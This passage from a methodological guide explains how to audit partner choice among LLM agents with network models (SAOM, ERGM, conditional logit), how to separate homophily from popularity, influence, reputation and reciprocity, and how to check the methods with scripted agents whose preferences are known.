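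An auditor can satisfy the model's assumption that agents have no memory by showing them only the current network, but this makes the simulation less like a deployed system. Alternatively, the auditor can let agents keep their memory and add a variable for each pair's history, such as the number of failed tasks up to the latest wave. The standard model also assumes that an actor considers only the immediate result of its next change, so it will misrepresent an agent that connects to one partner in order to reach another.

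A standard SAOM assumes that everyone has the same preferences, so it applies one set of coefficients to all agents. Agents that share a base model and a prompt may meet this assumption better than people do. Agents on different models probably won't, given how much the coefficients varied between models in *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*. The auditor can allow for known differences by letting an effect vary with the sender's base model, so that A and B agents have separate coefficients for choosing their own kind.

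Unknown differences between agents are harder to handle and can resemble other effects. Ceoldo and colleagues reanalysed the ties among 39 people at a tailor's shop in Zambia, where earlier studies had found strong triadic closure. They let each person have a different tendency to form ties and concluded that this was a serious alternative to including closure and similar effects. If some personas make agents much more sociable than others, an auditor who ignores this could report closure that isn't there.

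Of the four, the limited view and the memory seem hardest to reconcile with realistic LLM agents. No one appears to have measured how much either distorts a SAOM fitted to such agents.

### How the SAOM differs from the ERGM

According to Block, Stadtfeld and Snijders (2019) in *Forms of Dependence*, the main difference is that the ERGM is defined on the network and the SAOM on the transition from one network to the next. The temporal ERGM lies between them and gives the probability of a whole wave given earlier ones. The STERGM is a special case of the temporal ERGM.

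| | ERGM | Temporal ERGM | SAOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it explains | One network | Each wave, given earlier ones | The changes between waves |
| Steps between waves | None | Not modelled | Single changes, each by one agent |
| Memory | None | As many earlier waves as the analyst includes | The current network only |
| If waves are further apart | Does not apply | Coefficients can change | The rate changes, the other coefficients should not |
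| What agents see | No assumption | No assumption | Every change open to them |

A reciprocity coefficient of 1.6 in a SAOM is not the same finding as one of 1.6 in an ERGM, even though the counts in the two models look much the same. If a typical SAOM runs for long enough, its networks settle into a stable pattern, but Butts (2023) explains in *Continuous Time Graph Processes with Known ERGM Equilibria* that researchers can write down the formula for that pattern only in trivial cases. Some special versions of the SAOM settle into a known ERGM, but researchers rarely use them.

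Leifeld and Cranmer tested how much the difference matters. They simulated 100 series of five waves among 20 actors using a SAOM, and another 100 using a temporal ERGM. They then fitted both models to each series without its last wave and predicted the ties in that wave. On average, each model did better on the series it had generated, although the SAOM's advantage was small and statistically significant on only one of two measures. The gap disappeared when they allowed only temporal ERGMs in which ties tended to persist. Both models reproduced features such as the number of shared partners about equally well. For lasting partnerships, the choice of model may therefore matter less than the debate suggests.

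They also used friendships among 26 pupils in a Dutch school class, where the temporal ERGM seemed to predict much better than the SAOM. It also showed no significant triadic closure, while the SAOM showed plenty. But Block, Hollway and colleagues (2019) found in *"Predicting" after peeking into the future* that three of the temporal ERGM's terms used each pupil's number of ties in the same wave it was supposed to predict. With standard terms, the temporal ERGM predicted no better than the SAOM, and the differences in the coefficients disappeared.

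In their corrigendum to *A theoretical and empirical comparison of the temporal exponential random graph model* (2022), Leifeld and Cranmer accepted that the error invalidates the example. The simulations did not contain the error, so they still stand. Block and colleagues' rerun isn't a perfect test either, because they replaced the terms for triadic closure as well as the three faulty ones.

The two sides still disagree about how to compare the models. Block, Hollway and colleagues argue in their published critique, *Circular specifications and "predicting" with information from the future* (2022), that predicting individual ties is the wrong test. Leifeld and Cranmer reply that an analyst can't remove the SAOM's built-in theory of how actors update their ties, and can test it only by predicting new data. The disagreement matters less in a simulation, where the auditor can read the rule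 for updating ties in the code.

That rule is also the best guide to choosing a model. If agents take turns, make one change at a time and can see the whole pool, a SAOM describes the process closely. If they all choose at once or form whole teams, a temporal ERGM makes fewer false assumptions. When the rule is unknown, as on a public platform, it makes sense to fit both models. If their results differ on whether agents prefer partners with the same base model, the finding depends on assumptions about timing, and the auditor should not report a preference until they have checked those assumptions.

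## Telling homophily, reciprocity, popularity and status apart

An ERGM, a SAOM or a conditional logit can separate the explanations for a tie only if it has a term for each one and the data include choices for which they predict different partners. If every highly rated agent also has many followers, no formula can separate the effect of ratings from the effect of follower counts. Researchers who study people often cannot avoid this problem, but an auditor who runs a simulation can create the missing combinations.

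### Homophily or a more attractive group

If agents run on two base models, A and B, there are four kinds of tie: A to A, A to B, B to A and B to B. An ERGM can describe them with an edges term, a sender term for ties from A agents, a receiver term for ties to A agents and a similarity term for ties between agents on the same model.

| Tie | Log-odds, other things being equal |
|---|---|
| A to A | edges + sender + receiver + similarity |
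| A to B | edges + sender |
| B to A | edges + receiver |
| B to B | edges + similarity |

Adding the two same-model rows and subtracting the two mixed ones leaves twice the similarity coefficient. That coefficient therefore measures homophily after allowing for how active and how attractive each group is. Snijders and Lomi (2018) explain in *Beyond Homophily* that the activity, attractiveness and similarity terms cover every combination of sender and receiver when a trait has two categories.

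Leaving one of these effects out of the model can create apparent homophily or hide real homophily. In the earlier example, where all 60 agents are twice as likely to pick any given A agent as any given B agent, a conditional logit with only a same-model column would make agents appear 1.36 times as likely to pick a candidate on their own model. If B agents were the attractive ones, the figure would be 0.68, which looks as if agents avoid their own model. Adding a receiver column corrects both figures.

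Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, collected over a million decisions that seem to reflect both kinds of preference. They used four fairly small LLMs (Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout) and ran each experiment 30 times. Each network began with four members and, in the main experiments, grew to 350. Every newcomer saw how many connections each of 50 random members had, along with one social attribute such as gender or political orientation, and chose three of them.

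All four models favoured members who shared the newcomer's attribute, most strongly for political orientation. But the ties between groups were lopsided. Male newcomers chose female members far more often than female newcomers chose male members. Newcomers without a college degree chose graduates more often than the reverse, and so did newcomers who did not practise a religion when choosing members who did.

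For gender, about 45% of ties joined two female members and about 25% joined two male ones. If half the newcomers were female, then female newcomers chose their own gender about 90% of the time and male newcomers did so about half the time. We would expect both figures if every newcomer were three times as likely to pick its own gender and also three times as likely to pick a female member. The two preferences multiply to odds of nine to one for female newcomers and cancel out for male newcomers, so an auditor who looked only at the male newcomers would see no homophily.

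Mehdizadeh and Hilbert did not fit a model with separate terms, so this split is only a rough reconstruction. Popularity may also have contributed, because the favoured groups ended up with significantly more connections and the prompt displayed those numbers. Later newcomers may therefore have chosen female members partly for being well connected. The experiment also did not control for the members' random names, and LLMs can prefer some strings of letters to others. Such preferences are unlikely to explain the strongest results, since clustering by political orientation exceeded 0.95 on a scale where 1 means complete separation. A bigger limitation is that the prompt gave newcomers little other information about members. Group preferences might be much weaker if profiles also listed skills and prices.

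Swapping the model labels between otherwise identical profiles can show whether agents prefer their own model or prefer model A regardless of their own. If the A label makes a candidate equally more likely to be chosen by A and B senders (the agents choosing partners), the preference is a receiver effect. If the label makes A senders more likely to choose the candidate and B senders less likely, the preference is homophily.

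### When the trait is a number

Ratings, prices and other numerical traits need more terms. Snijders and Lomi distinguish four tendencies that can operate together:

- homophily, where agents choose others with similar values;
- aspiration, where everyone is drawn to high values;
- conformity, where everyone is drawn to some common value, such as a normal price;
- sociability, where agents with high values make more ties.

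Analysts usually include only the absolute difference between the two agents' values, which can represent homophily but none of the others. Snijders and Lomi propose this score for a tie from agent i to agent j:

θ₁(vⱼ − vᵢ)² + θ₂vⱼ² + θ₃vⱼ + θ₄vᵢ

Here vᵢ is the sender's value and vⱼ is the receiver's. A negative θ₁ indicates homophily. A negative θ₂ draws all senders towards a common value, −θ₃/(2θ₂). When that value is high, the effect is called aspiration. θ₄ accounts for sociability.

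Suppose agents have ratings from 1 to 5, with θ₁ = −0.3, θ₂ = −0.1 and θ₃ = 1. The common value is then 5, and the most attractive receiver lies between it and the sender's own rating. A sender rated 1 is most drawn to receivers rated 2, and a sender rated 4 to those rated 4.25. Every sender rated below 5 is therefore most drawn to receivers rated slightly above itself, whereas a model with only the difference term would make each sender most drawn to receivers with its own rating.

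In later slides also called *Beyond Homophily*, Snijders and Lomi (2023) applied a five-term version to advice among 75 MBA students in Italy. Students tended to ask others with similar exam grades, and this remained clear after allowing for the other tendencies. The pull towards a common value had about a tenth of the weight of homophily and was not statistically significant. The usual reading was largely right here, but confirming that required fitting the other terms.

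Agents can also end up with similarly rated partners even when none of them prefers similar partners. If everyone wants a top-rated partner but each agent can accept only a few, the top-rated agents may pair up, leaving the others to pair with one another. The auditor can test for this by letting every candidate accept unlimited work, which should remove any sorting caused by competition.

### Homophily or opportunity

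Agents can only choose partners they come across, so their choices may reflect who was available rather than whom they prefer. Kossinets and Watts showed how strongly shared contacts and activities limit whom people meet. If the program assigns the candidates, randomizing each agent's list solves this problem. Availability and preference are harder to separate when agents find candidates themselves, because their searches may already reflect a preference.

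In *Small-Group Interactions Reduce Homophily by Muting Directed Search*, Galeotti, Qamar and Szeidl (2026) studied homophily among MBA students whose school had placed them in small groups almost at random. Students made many more friends across gender and ethnic lines within these groups than in the wider class. In surveys, they reported only a weak preference for friends like themselves but a strong tendency to approach similar people first. Galeotti and colleagues estimate that this directed search accounts for much of the students' homophily.

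An LLM agent with a searchable directory could behave the same way. If an agent on model A searches for "coding agents on model A" and then picks one from the results, a conditional logit fitted to those results will show no homophily because every candidate runs on model A. The auditor should log the search as a separate choice. Running the same tasks with random lists of candidates in place of the search tool would show how much of the homophily comes from searching.

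Triadic closure limits opportunity in a similar way. A term for shared partners can separate closure from homophily if enough pairs of agents on different models have partners in common. In a pool split evenly between two models, where 60% of ties are same-model, 48% of partners' partners run on the other model. At 90%, only 18% do, so the estimates rest on far fewer informative cases.

The auditor can separate the effect of having the same model from that of having a shared partner by giving the sender lists of four candidates: one that has the same model as the sender and a partner in common with it, one that has only the same model, one that has only a partner in common, and one that has neither. The sender's choices then show which factor it gives more weight, however segregated the network has become.

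### Homophily or influence

When a trait can change, as opinions, writing style and choice of tools can, linked agents may be alike because they chose similar partners or because they became more alike after linking.

It might seem enough to record which came first, but Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, prove that it generally is not. Suppose that two agents, Ann and Bob, have hidden instructions to be cautious. This makes them more likely to become partners, and it also makes each of them more likely to adopt a security tool at some point. Bob adopts the tool in week 1 and Ann in week 2. The argument that this looks like influence even if Ann never noticed Bob's tool has three steps:

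1. Bob's adoption is evidence that he is cautious.
2. Because cautious agents tend to become partners, Bob's caution is evidence that Ann is cautious too.
3. Ann's caution makes her more likely to adopt the tool later.

Bob's past behaviour therefore predicts Ann's future behaviour without affecting it. Controlling for Ann's own past behaviour does not remove the problem, because it only partly reveals her hidden trait. Assuming that all the relationships between variables are linear does not remove it either.

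One-sided ties can suggest influence where there is none. If Ann names Bob as a friend but Bob does not name Ann, influence should run mainly from Bob to Ann, whereas a shared trait might be expected to work equally in both directions. Some researchers had therefore hoped to detect influence by comparing the two directions. Shalizi and Thomas ran 5,000 simulations of 400 people with a hidden trait and no influence. The estimated effect was larger in the direction of supposed influence in about 77% of the simulations. This happened because people tended to name friends near the middle of the trait's range, where behaviour depended on the trait differently than at the extremes.

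Conversely, copying can be mistaken for the effect of a trait. In another simulation, people with the same trait tended to be linked. They made their initial choices by coin flip, then repeatedly copied random neighbours. After a while, their choices lined up with the trait, although the trait had no effect on what they chose, and the direction of the association flipped within a single run. An auditor could similarly conclude from one run that agents on model A prefer a certain tool when they have only copied it from each other. Such accidental associations should cancel out over many independent runs.

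Shared surroundings are a further complication. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) points out that linked people often face the same conditions, which can change them in the same way. Two agents working on one codebase may adopt the same library because the codebase already uses it.

These results limit what a co-evolution SAOM like that of Whetsell and Yang can establish. Its estimates are valid only if the model's form is right and the measured traits capture whatever affects both ties and behaviour. The second condition is hard to defend on a public platform where owners' prompts are hidden. On Chirper.ai, for example, linked agents became about six times as similar over a year. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* treats this as consistent with influence, but a common cause could also produce it.

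When recording begins also matters. *Network Analysis in Communication Research* (2026), a review, compares two SAOM studies of pupils' media preferences. In five newly formed classes, the estimates of influence shrank when the model also allowed for selection and for pupils naming the same programmes. In three established year groups, the estimates of influence were positive even with such terms in the model. But the review notes that these pupils may have finished choosing their friends before the study began, in which case the data would not capture that selection.

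In a simulation, the auditor knows every agent's prompt, tools and base model and can include them in the analysis. The auditor can also randomly assign personas and opinions before the first choice. This shows whether those traits affect whom agents choose, because nothing else about the agents differs systematically with them.

Randomising traits is not enough to measure influence, because similar agents are linked again as soon as they choose partners, and the argument about Ann and Bob applies. The auditor needs a further intervention. One is to assign partners at random in some runs. Any extra convergence between partners, compared with agents who are not linked, then comes from their contact or from something they share because of it, such as a joint task. Another is to leave the ties alone and change a random set of agents, for example by instructing them to adopt a new tool. If their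 partners adopt it more often than the partners of unchanged agents do, the changed agents are influencing their partners.

Shalizi and Thomas suggest a fallback for observational data. The analyst randomly splits everyone into two halves, tests whether behaviour in one half predicts later behaviour in the other, and repeats this with many splits. The method does not select pairs by their ties, so it avoids the second step of the argument. However, it may have little power to detect influence, and it still fails if one agent's hidden traits can affect another by a route other than the first agent's observed behaviour.

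### Homophily or concern for reputation

An agent may favour its own group because it likes similar partners or because it has learned that they treat it well. Chen separated these two explanations in fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models.

Each society typically had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other, and each agent kept a log of its dealings. Chen then asked the agents to make single decisions with or without the group labels and with or without the log. In one version of the task, the agent had to give all ten points away, while in the other it could keep some for itself.

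The figures below show how many more points the candidate from the agent's own group received than the outsider. The label and history columns show how much each added to this difference. In the log for the last column, groups favoured their own members, but the candidate from the agent's group had been stingy to the agent and the outsider had been generous.

| Model | Label alone, giving is free | Label alone, giving has a cost | Added by history, giving has a cost | Stingy member against generous outsider |
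|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −4.0 |

The label mattered a great deal when the sender lost nothing by giving, and much less when the sender had to give something up. In the second case, history had a larger effect than the label on most models, and this effect extended to strangers with the same label. A test in which the sender loses nothing by its choice of partner may therefore greatly overstate homophily, so the sender's own results should depend on whom it picks.

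Chen also wrote artificial histories to see what the agents had learned. After a history of equal sharing, agents barely favoured their own group. After a history in which their group favoured the other one, all the models favoured the other group too. GPT-6 Astra had seemed impartial because it shared equally from the first round and so never saw anything else. After a history of groups favouring themselves, it gave its own group 5.6 more points. Chen concludes that these agents conform to the behaviour they observe and have no fixed preference for their own group.

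When the group's behaviour conflicted with the individual's record, eleven of the OpenAI models followed the record and the four smallest followed the group. In another test, Chen hid the labels and gave the candidates new names so that agents could not recognise them. Favouritism fell to about zero on fourteen of the fifteen OpenAI models. So if bias persists after an auditor hides the labels, the agents may only be remembering who has treated them well.

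This is strong evidence that reputation and group behaviour can be mistaken for homophily. The size of the effects is less certain, because rewording the prompt removed the history effect on some smaller and mid-sized models. Dividing points between two candidates also differs from choosing a partner, and the groups were unrelated to base models. Agents might have real expectations about how another model performs, which they could not have about a group called Gold.

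The statistical model should include the same-model term, the candidate's past treatment of the sender, and the general record of the candidate's group. The effects of the same-model term and the group's record are hard to separate within one run, because all members of a group share the same record. The auditor can use scripted histories to vary that record between runs. Within each run, some trials should offer the sender a choice between a poor partner that runs the sender's model and a good partner that runs a different one.

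### Popularity, status and ability

Agents with many followers often have high ratings and do good work. In *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) examined 3,050 Moltbook posts and compared the posting agents' follower counts with their karma, the platform's reputation score. Follower count had a correlation of 0.43 with karma and 0.25 with number of posts. Ting and colleagues infer that agents prefer to follow others with a proven record.

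The correlation is compatible with that explanation, but also with several others. Followers may see more of an author's posts and upvote them, so that popularity produces karma. Good posts may earn both followers and karma. Agents may also follow high-karma authors only because the feed favours them. And since a few accounts hold most of the followers, a handful of authors could largely determine the correlation.

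The main obstacle to a clear answer on Moltbook is the lack of information on quality, on what each agent saw and on which score rose first. The overlap between the two scores is a smaller problem. In an ordinary regression, a correlation of 0.43 between two predictors raises the variance of their coefficient estimates by only about 23%, which a somewhat larger sample would offset. At a correlation of 0.9, the variance would be more than five times as high as with uncorrelated predictors.

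An auditor with a series of snapshots could test whether karma in one week predicts new followers in the next among authors with the same number of followers. An ERGM would need gwidegree for popularity and a receiver term for karma, and a SAOM would need the equivalent effects. Both models would also need a measure of ability, such as the share of past tasks that an agent completed correctly. Without it, agents that choose partners for their good work could appear to choose them for their ratings.

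In a simulation, the rule that decides which agents meet can make some agents popular on its own. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) describes an experiment in which networks grew among 100 agents of two types, which answered questions together or debated. At each step, the program picked a sender and a receiver. The sender wrote a message to persuade the receiver to connect, and the receiver decided how many tokens, how many further rounds of conversation and how much reasoning to devote to the connection.

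When the types differed only in their model, the one with the stronger model generally became more influential, as GPT-4.1 did over GPT-4.1 mini. Roles assigned in the prompt could reverse this. When all agents ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, Explainers had more influence than Verifiers, and Proponents had more than Opponents. The pattern mostly persisted when the Explainers and Proponents used the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite while the Verifiers and Opponents stayed on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

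Zhang and Krishnamurthy held the finished networks fixed and let the agents exchange information for five rounds. Correct answers became more common when the more reliable type of agent was central, and hallucinations became more common when it was not.

The experiment provides less evidence about why agents became central. The program chose each sender's and receiver's type partly according to how much communication that type had already sent or received. If one type had received 70% of the communication, up to about 70% of the next receivers would be of that type, even if only half of the agents were. Zhang and Krishnamurthy acknowledge that visibility and the agents' decisions jointly shaped the result. The agents also never picked a partner from a list, so their decisions show how much they invested in a connection, but not whom they would have chosen.

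The measure of influence adds to the problem because it divides the communication a type sends by the communication it receives. Explaining involves sending information and verifying involves receiving it, so Explainers might score higher even if nobody regarded them as more important. An auditor could check this by rerunning the experiment with every agent equally likely to be a sender or receiver, and counting how often agents choose each role from a list.

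**A factorial test can separate popularity from status.** The program shows each candidate's follower count and rating but sets them independently, so that all combinations occur equally often. Suppose that each list has four otherwise identical candidates, and that agents choose them as follows:

| Candidate | 2 followers | 40 followers |
|---|---|---|
| Rating 3.5 | 10% | 15% |
| Rating 4.8 | 30% | 45% |

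Having 40 followers makes a candidate 1.5 times as likely to be picked at either rating, and the higher rating makes it three times as likely at either follower count. In a natural network that contained only the 10% and 45% candidates, the auditor would see a ratio of 4.5 and could not tell how much of it came from followers and how much from the rating. In a conditional logit, the coefficients would be 0.41 for followers and 1.10 for the rating. If followers mattered more at one rating than at the other, the model would also need an interaction term.

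Randomising the model label in the same way would test homophily in the same trials. The program should also vary the gaps between values, because their size affects the comparison. A rating of 4.8 against 4.7 might matter less than 40 followers against 2. Extreme combinations, such as thousands of followers with the lowest possible rating, may look like errors or fraud, so they are best left out.

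Some lists should omit the rating, and others should add a reliable record of past performance. If follower counts affect choices only when agents have no better information, the agents are probably using them as a sign of quality. In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's baseline, newcomers mostly chose the best-connected members on the list, but the number of connections was the only information they had.

To test whether senders respond to ability, the auditor can keep a candidate's profile the same and change the model that does its work. They can notice the change only through the results. If they move to partners with better results after a few tasks, they respond to ability. If they stay with partners that have good ratings but poor results, status outweighs ability in their choices.

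### Reciprocity, repeated contact and shared tasks

Ties can run in both directions without any agent returning a favour. Suppose that one pair of agents in ten shares a task. Each agent delegates to a given agent with a probability of 20% if they share a task and 2% if they don't, regardless of what the other agent does. Then 3.8% of all possible ties will exist, and 11.5% of the existing ties will be mutual. An auditor who compared the two figures would conclude that agents are three times as likely to delegate to those who have delegated to them.

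Adding a term for pairs that share a task would remove this false reciprocity. Repeated contact needs its own term, such as the number of times two agents have worked together, regardless of who started it. An agent with a memory may return to a familiar agent because it knows what to expect. The model should also count the sender's earlier delegations to the candidate, since agents may repeat past choices.

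These terms often overlap, because an agent that has chosen you is also one that you have worked with. The auditor can separate the two by creating three kinds of history at random:

- the candidate chose the sender for an earlier task;
- the program assigned the two to an equivalent task;
- the two have never worked together.

Suppose senders later pick these candidates 30%, 22% and 12% of the time. Contact then accounts for 10 percentage points (22 − 12) and reciprocity for another 8 (30 − 22). The tasks must go equally well in the first two cases, or the sender may be responding to the candidate's ability. The sender must also know who arranged the earlier task.

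Repeated runs provide another check. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) examines fifty agents that have personas and memories and contact each other freely across three platforms. It argues that a single run cannot show whether a tie is reproducible or just one possible outcome. If two agents become partners in nearly every run, regardless of which one moves first, the likely reason is their personas or tasks. If one agent chooses the other mainly in runs where the other chose it first, reciprocity is more plausible. Randomizing which agent can act first makes this comparison fair.

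### Summary of the pairs

| Effect | What can look like it | What to include in the model | Experiment that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homophily | One group is more active or attractive | Sender, receiver and similarity terms together | Swap model labels between identical profiles and show them to senders on both models |
| Homophily | Limited opportunity or directed search | Only the candidates that the sender could choose; searches as separate choices | Replace searches with random lists |
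| Homophily | Triadic closure | Number of shared partners | Offer every combination of same or different model and shared or no shared partner |
| Homophily | Influence | Selection and influence in a co-evolution SAOM, with all known common causes | Randomise traits to test selection; randomise partners or change some agents' behaviour to test influence |
| Homophily | Concern for reputation | The candidate's record and its group's record | Pair a poor partner on the same model with a good one on another, at a cost to the sender |
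| Popularity | Status | Incoming ties, rating and exposure | Show follower count and rating independently |
| Popularity or status | Ability | Measured performance on past tasks | Change the model behind an unchanged profile |
| Reciprocity | Repeated contact | Number of earlier contacts and the sender's own past choices | Compare candidates that chose the sender with candidates that the program assigned |
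| Reciprocity | Shared tasks | Whether the pair shares a task | Assign tasks at random |

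## Testing the method on agents whose preferences are known

An auditor who fits a statistical model to the choices of LLM agents doesn't know the agents' true preferences, so they can't check the estimates directly. If the same-model coefficient is 0.4, the agents may prefer partners that run on the same LLM, or the auditor may be mistaking some other habit for that preference. A recovery test can show how often such mistakes happen. The auditor replaces the LLM with a short script whose preferences they have set, runs the same society, fits the same statistical model and compares the estimates with the preferences in the script.

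### Writing the script

Everything except the decision stays the same, including the pool of agents, the order of turns, the candidate lists and the analysis code. Where the program would have called the LLM, it now does three things:

1. It gives each candidate a score from the auditor's weights, such as 0.3 for running on the sender's model and 1.5 for having chosen the sender before.
2. It adds a random number to each score, drawn from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right).
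3. It picks the candidate with the highest total.

With Gumbel noise, the script's choices follow exactly the probabilities of a conditional logit with those weights. The same method works for a SAOM if the script also scores the options of dropping a tie and changing nothing. *Preference or opportunity?* (2009) used the SAOM's choice rule in this way to simulate friendships between ethnic groups in an artificial school.

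An ERGM's coefficients describe the finished network, so a weight of 0.3 in the script won't necessarily produce a coefficient of 0.3. The auditor can still check whether the same-model coefficient stays near zero when the script ignores base models and becomes positive when the script favours agents that share the sender's base model.

### What to record

Take one run in which 60 agents, 45 on model A and 15 on model B, each make ten choices from lists of six random candidates. With columns for "same model" and "runs on model A", a conditional logit should estimate the same-model coefficient with a standard error of about 0.12. Suppose the script's weight is 0.3, which makes a same-model candidate 1.35 times as likely to be picked. The auditor repeats the simulation and the fit 500 times and records:

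- Bias: the average estimate minus 0.3.
- Interval coverage: the share of 95% confidence intervals that contain 0.3. If it is well below 95%, the estimates are biased or the standard errors are too small.
- Missed effects: the share of repeats in which the coefficient is not statistically significant. In this example it would be about 29%, so the test's power, its chance of detecting the effect, is 71%.
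- False positives: the share of repeats with a significant coefficient after the auditor has set the weight to zero. At the usual threshold this should be about 5%.

*Statistical Power in Longitudinal Network Studies* (Stadtfeld, Snijders and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula for checking whether a design is large enough. Under this formula, a test has 80% power if the true coefficient is about 2.8 times its standard error. For a single run, the smallest detectable coefficient is therefore 0.34, which makes a candidate 1.4 times as likely to be picked. Pooling 20 runs cuts the standard error to about 0.027 and the smallest detectable coefficient to about 0.075, or 1.08 times as likely. The 20-run design suggested earlier should therefore detect slight preferences, provided that they do not vary much from run to run.

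With 500 repeats, a true false-positive rate of 5% can be measured as anywhere from about 3% to 7% by chance. If the audit will pool 20 runs, each repeat needs 20 runs too. This is feasible because the script makes no LLM calls, and fitting the models takes most of the time. Stadtfeld and colleagues needed about a day on an ordinary computer to simulate 1,000 data sets and fit a SAOM to each, and they estimate that running the fits in parallel would take much less than an hour.

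### The protocol

The protocol below is a proposal for agents. It builds on two methods for testing SAOMs, the procedure of Stadtfeld and colleagues and the design in Jin Wang's *Simulation Studies of Power and Robustness in Models for Network Dynamics* (2007).

| Condition | Weights in the script | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Null | All five effects at zero | Each coefficient is significant in about 5% of repeats |
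| One effect at a time | One effect at a realistic strength, the other four at zero | The model finds that effect, and the other four stay at about 5% |
| All together | All five at realistic strengths | Bias, coverage and missed effects for each |
| All but one | As above, but with one effect at zero, each in turn | False positives for the effect at zero |

The null condition can expose faults in the program, such as a badge that model A's agents receive more often. It can also show whether the method detects effects that are absent. *Can longitudinal generalized estimating equation models distinguish network influence and homophily?* used scripted agents to test a regression method for repeated measurements. The method detected influence in all 1,000 simulations that contained it, but also in 91 of the 1,000 that did not, a false positive rate nearly twice the usual 5%.

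Scripting one effect at a time shows which effects the analysis fails to separate. If the script responds only to popularity and the same-model coefficient is significant in 30% of repeats, the auditor knows that popularity accounts for some of the apparent homophily. The last condition matters most for an audit because it shows whether an auditor can find no homophily when the other four effects are all present.

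Changing the weights can also change the number of ties. Wang switched closure and similarity on and off in all four combinations, and adjusted the outdegree coefficient to keep the number of ties roughly the same as in the original data. Without this adjustment, some networks of 50 actors had fewer than 100 ties, and the estimates hardly made sense. If agents are allowed to choose nobody, the auditor should adjust the script's tendency to do so in the same way.

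Realistic preference strengths can come from a small pilot with LLM agents or from published coefficients. Both are uncertain, so it makes sense to also try half and double those values, and the smallest preference the operator would care about. The auditor should run these tests before the main audit. Stadtfeld and colleagues warn against calculating a study's power afterwards from its own estimates to explain away a non-significant result, since the standard error already shows how uncertain that result is.

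The auditor should also use the same estimation method in the test and the audit. *No Free Lunch when Estimating Simulation Parameters* (2021) tried nine estimation algorithms on 41 simulation models, most of them unrelated to networks. Every algorithm failed on at least one parameter that could be estimated.

### Recovering the right terms

So far the auditor has known which effects to include. Forge, the automated search for ERGM terms mentioned earlier, is for analysts who don't. An LLM proposes terms, and statistical checks decide which ones to keep. To test it, Sun and Kejriwal used 60 networks of 120 nodes that came from known ERGMs, ten for each of six settings:

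- reciprocity;
- homophily;
- triadic closure;
- unequal numbers of ties per node;
- homophily with closure;
- reciprocity with homophily and closure.

GPT-5.4 received a summary of each network and its node attributes, but not the terms used to generate the network. It could choose from the terms edges, nodematch, gwesp, one for unequal numbers of ties and, in directed networks, mutual.

Forge found exactly the right set of terms for 47 of the 60 networks, or 78.3%. When GPT-5.4 proposed the terms directly, it was right 13.3% of the time, or 50.0% with worked examples in the prompt. If every model includes edges, the menu allows only 8 combinations for an undirected network and 16 for a directed one, so a random guess would be right 6% to 13% of the time, close to GPT-5.4's score without examples. Before any fitting, the best of the five LLMs tested ranked the right set first on only 11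 networks, so most of Forge's success came from the statistical checks and revisions that followed.

Forge also scored 90.8% on F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of selected terms that are correct) with recall (the share of correct terms that were selected). If the true terms are homophily and closure and the search adds reciprocity, precision is two thirds, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. F1 gives similar weight to extra and missing terms, but missing terms can matter more in an audit. An unnecessary closure term mostly makes the estimates more uncertain, whereas omitting a necessary one can lead to a false finding of homophily.

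Sun and Kejriwal report only totals, so it is unclear which settings produced the 13 failures. If the failures were spread evenly, Forge would have succeeded about 78% of the time in the two settings that combine effects. If they all fell in those two settings, it would have succeeded on only 7 of 20 networks, or 35%. These settings are the closest to a real audit, so the overall success rate could greatly overstate how well Forge would do in one.

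The benchmark tests an LLM-guided choice of terms. It provides little evidence about how accurately Forge estimates the size of the coefficients, although Forge got the direction of the effects right in 96.7% of cases. The true terms were always on the list of candidates, because the networks were generated from ERGMs built with terms from that list. LLM agents, however, form ties through a series of choices, and the causes of those ties may not match any term on the list.

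### Recovery and power in SAOMs

Wang simulated networks of 50 actors over three waves, with coefficients based on friendships among girls in the Scottish school data, and produced about 500 data sets per condition. When the fitted model had the same terms as the one that generated the data, any detectable bias was only about 0.02, the false positive rate was about 5% to 6%, and power was above 95% for both reciprocity (true coefficient 2.0) and closure (true coefficient 0.3).

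Power was only about 20% for two weaker effects, the tendencies of smokers to name more friends and to be named more often, each with a coefficient of 0.1. An audit needs the equivalent sender and receiver terms to distinguish homophily from a model's general attractiveness. An auditor who dropped these terms because they were not significant could mistake that attractiveness for homophily.

Stadtfeld and colleagues simulated friendships and opinions in four neighbouring communities of 30 people, then varied how many communities and waves a researcher would observe, using 200 data sets per design.

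| People observed | Waves | Homophily detected | Influence detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 5 | 100% | 97.5% |
| 120 | 2 | 99.5% | 34.5% |
| 60 | 3 | 99.5% | 34.5% |
| 30 | 5 | 97.5% | 28.5% |
| 30 | 2 | 34.5% | 10.0% |

Influence is harder to detect partly because each person has many possible ties but only one opinion. An auditor who studies only homophily by base model, which does not change, therefore needs less data than one who also studies influence. But the simulated homophily was strong, with a person about 4.5 times as likely to pick someone with the same opinion as someone with the opposite one, other things being equal.

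Even a large study can miss weaker effects. In a second set of simulations, with 742 pupils in 21 schools and two waves, a coefficient of 0.4 for homophily on delinquency was significant only 30% of the time, and a coefficient of 0.6 only 53%. The pupils named an average of 1.4 friends each, and their delinquency varied little. When about 20% of pupils were missing from each wave, power to detect the weaker effect fell to about 5%, no better than chance. An audit could be equally uninformative if a fifth of its agents crashed.

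From experience, Stadtfeld and colleagues suggest that the information about network effects in a sparse network grows very roughly with

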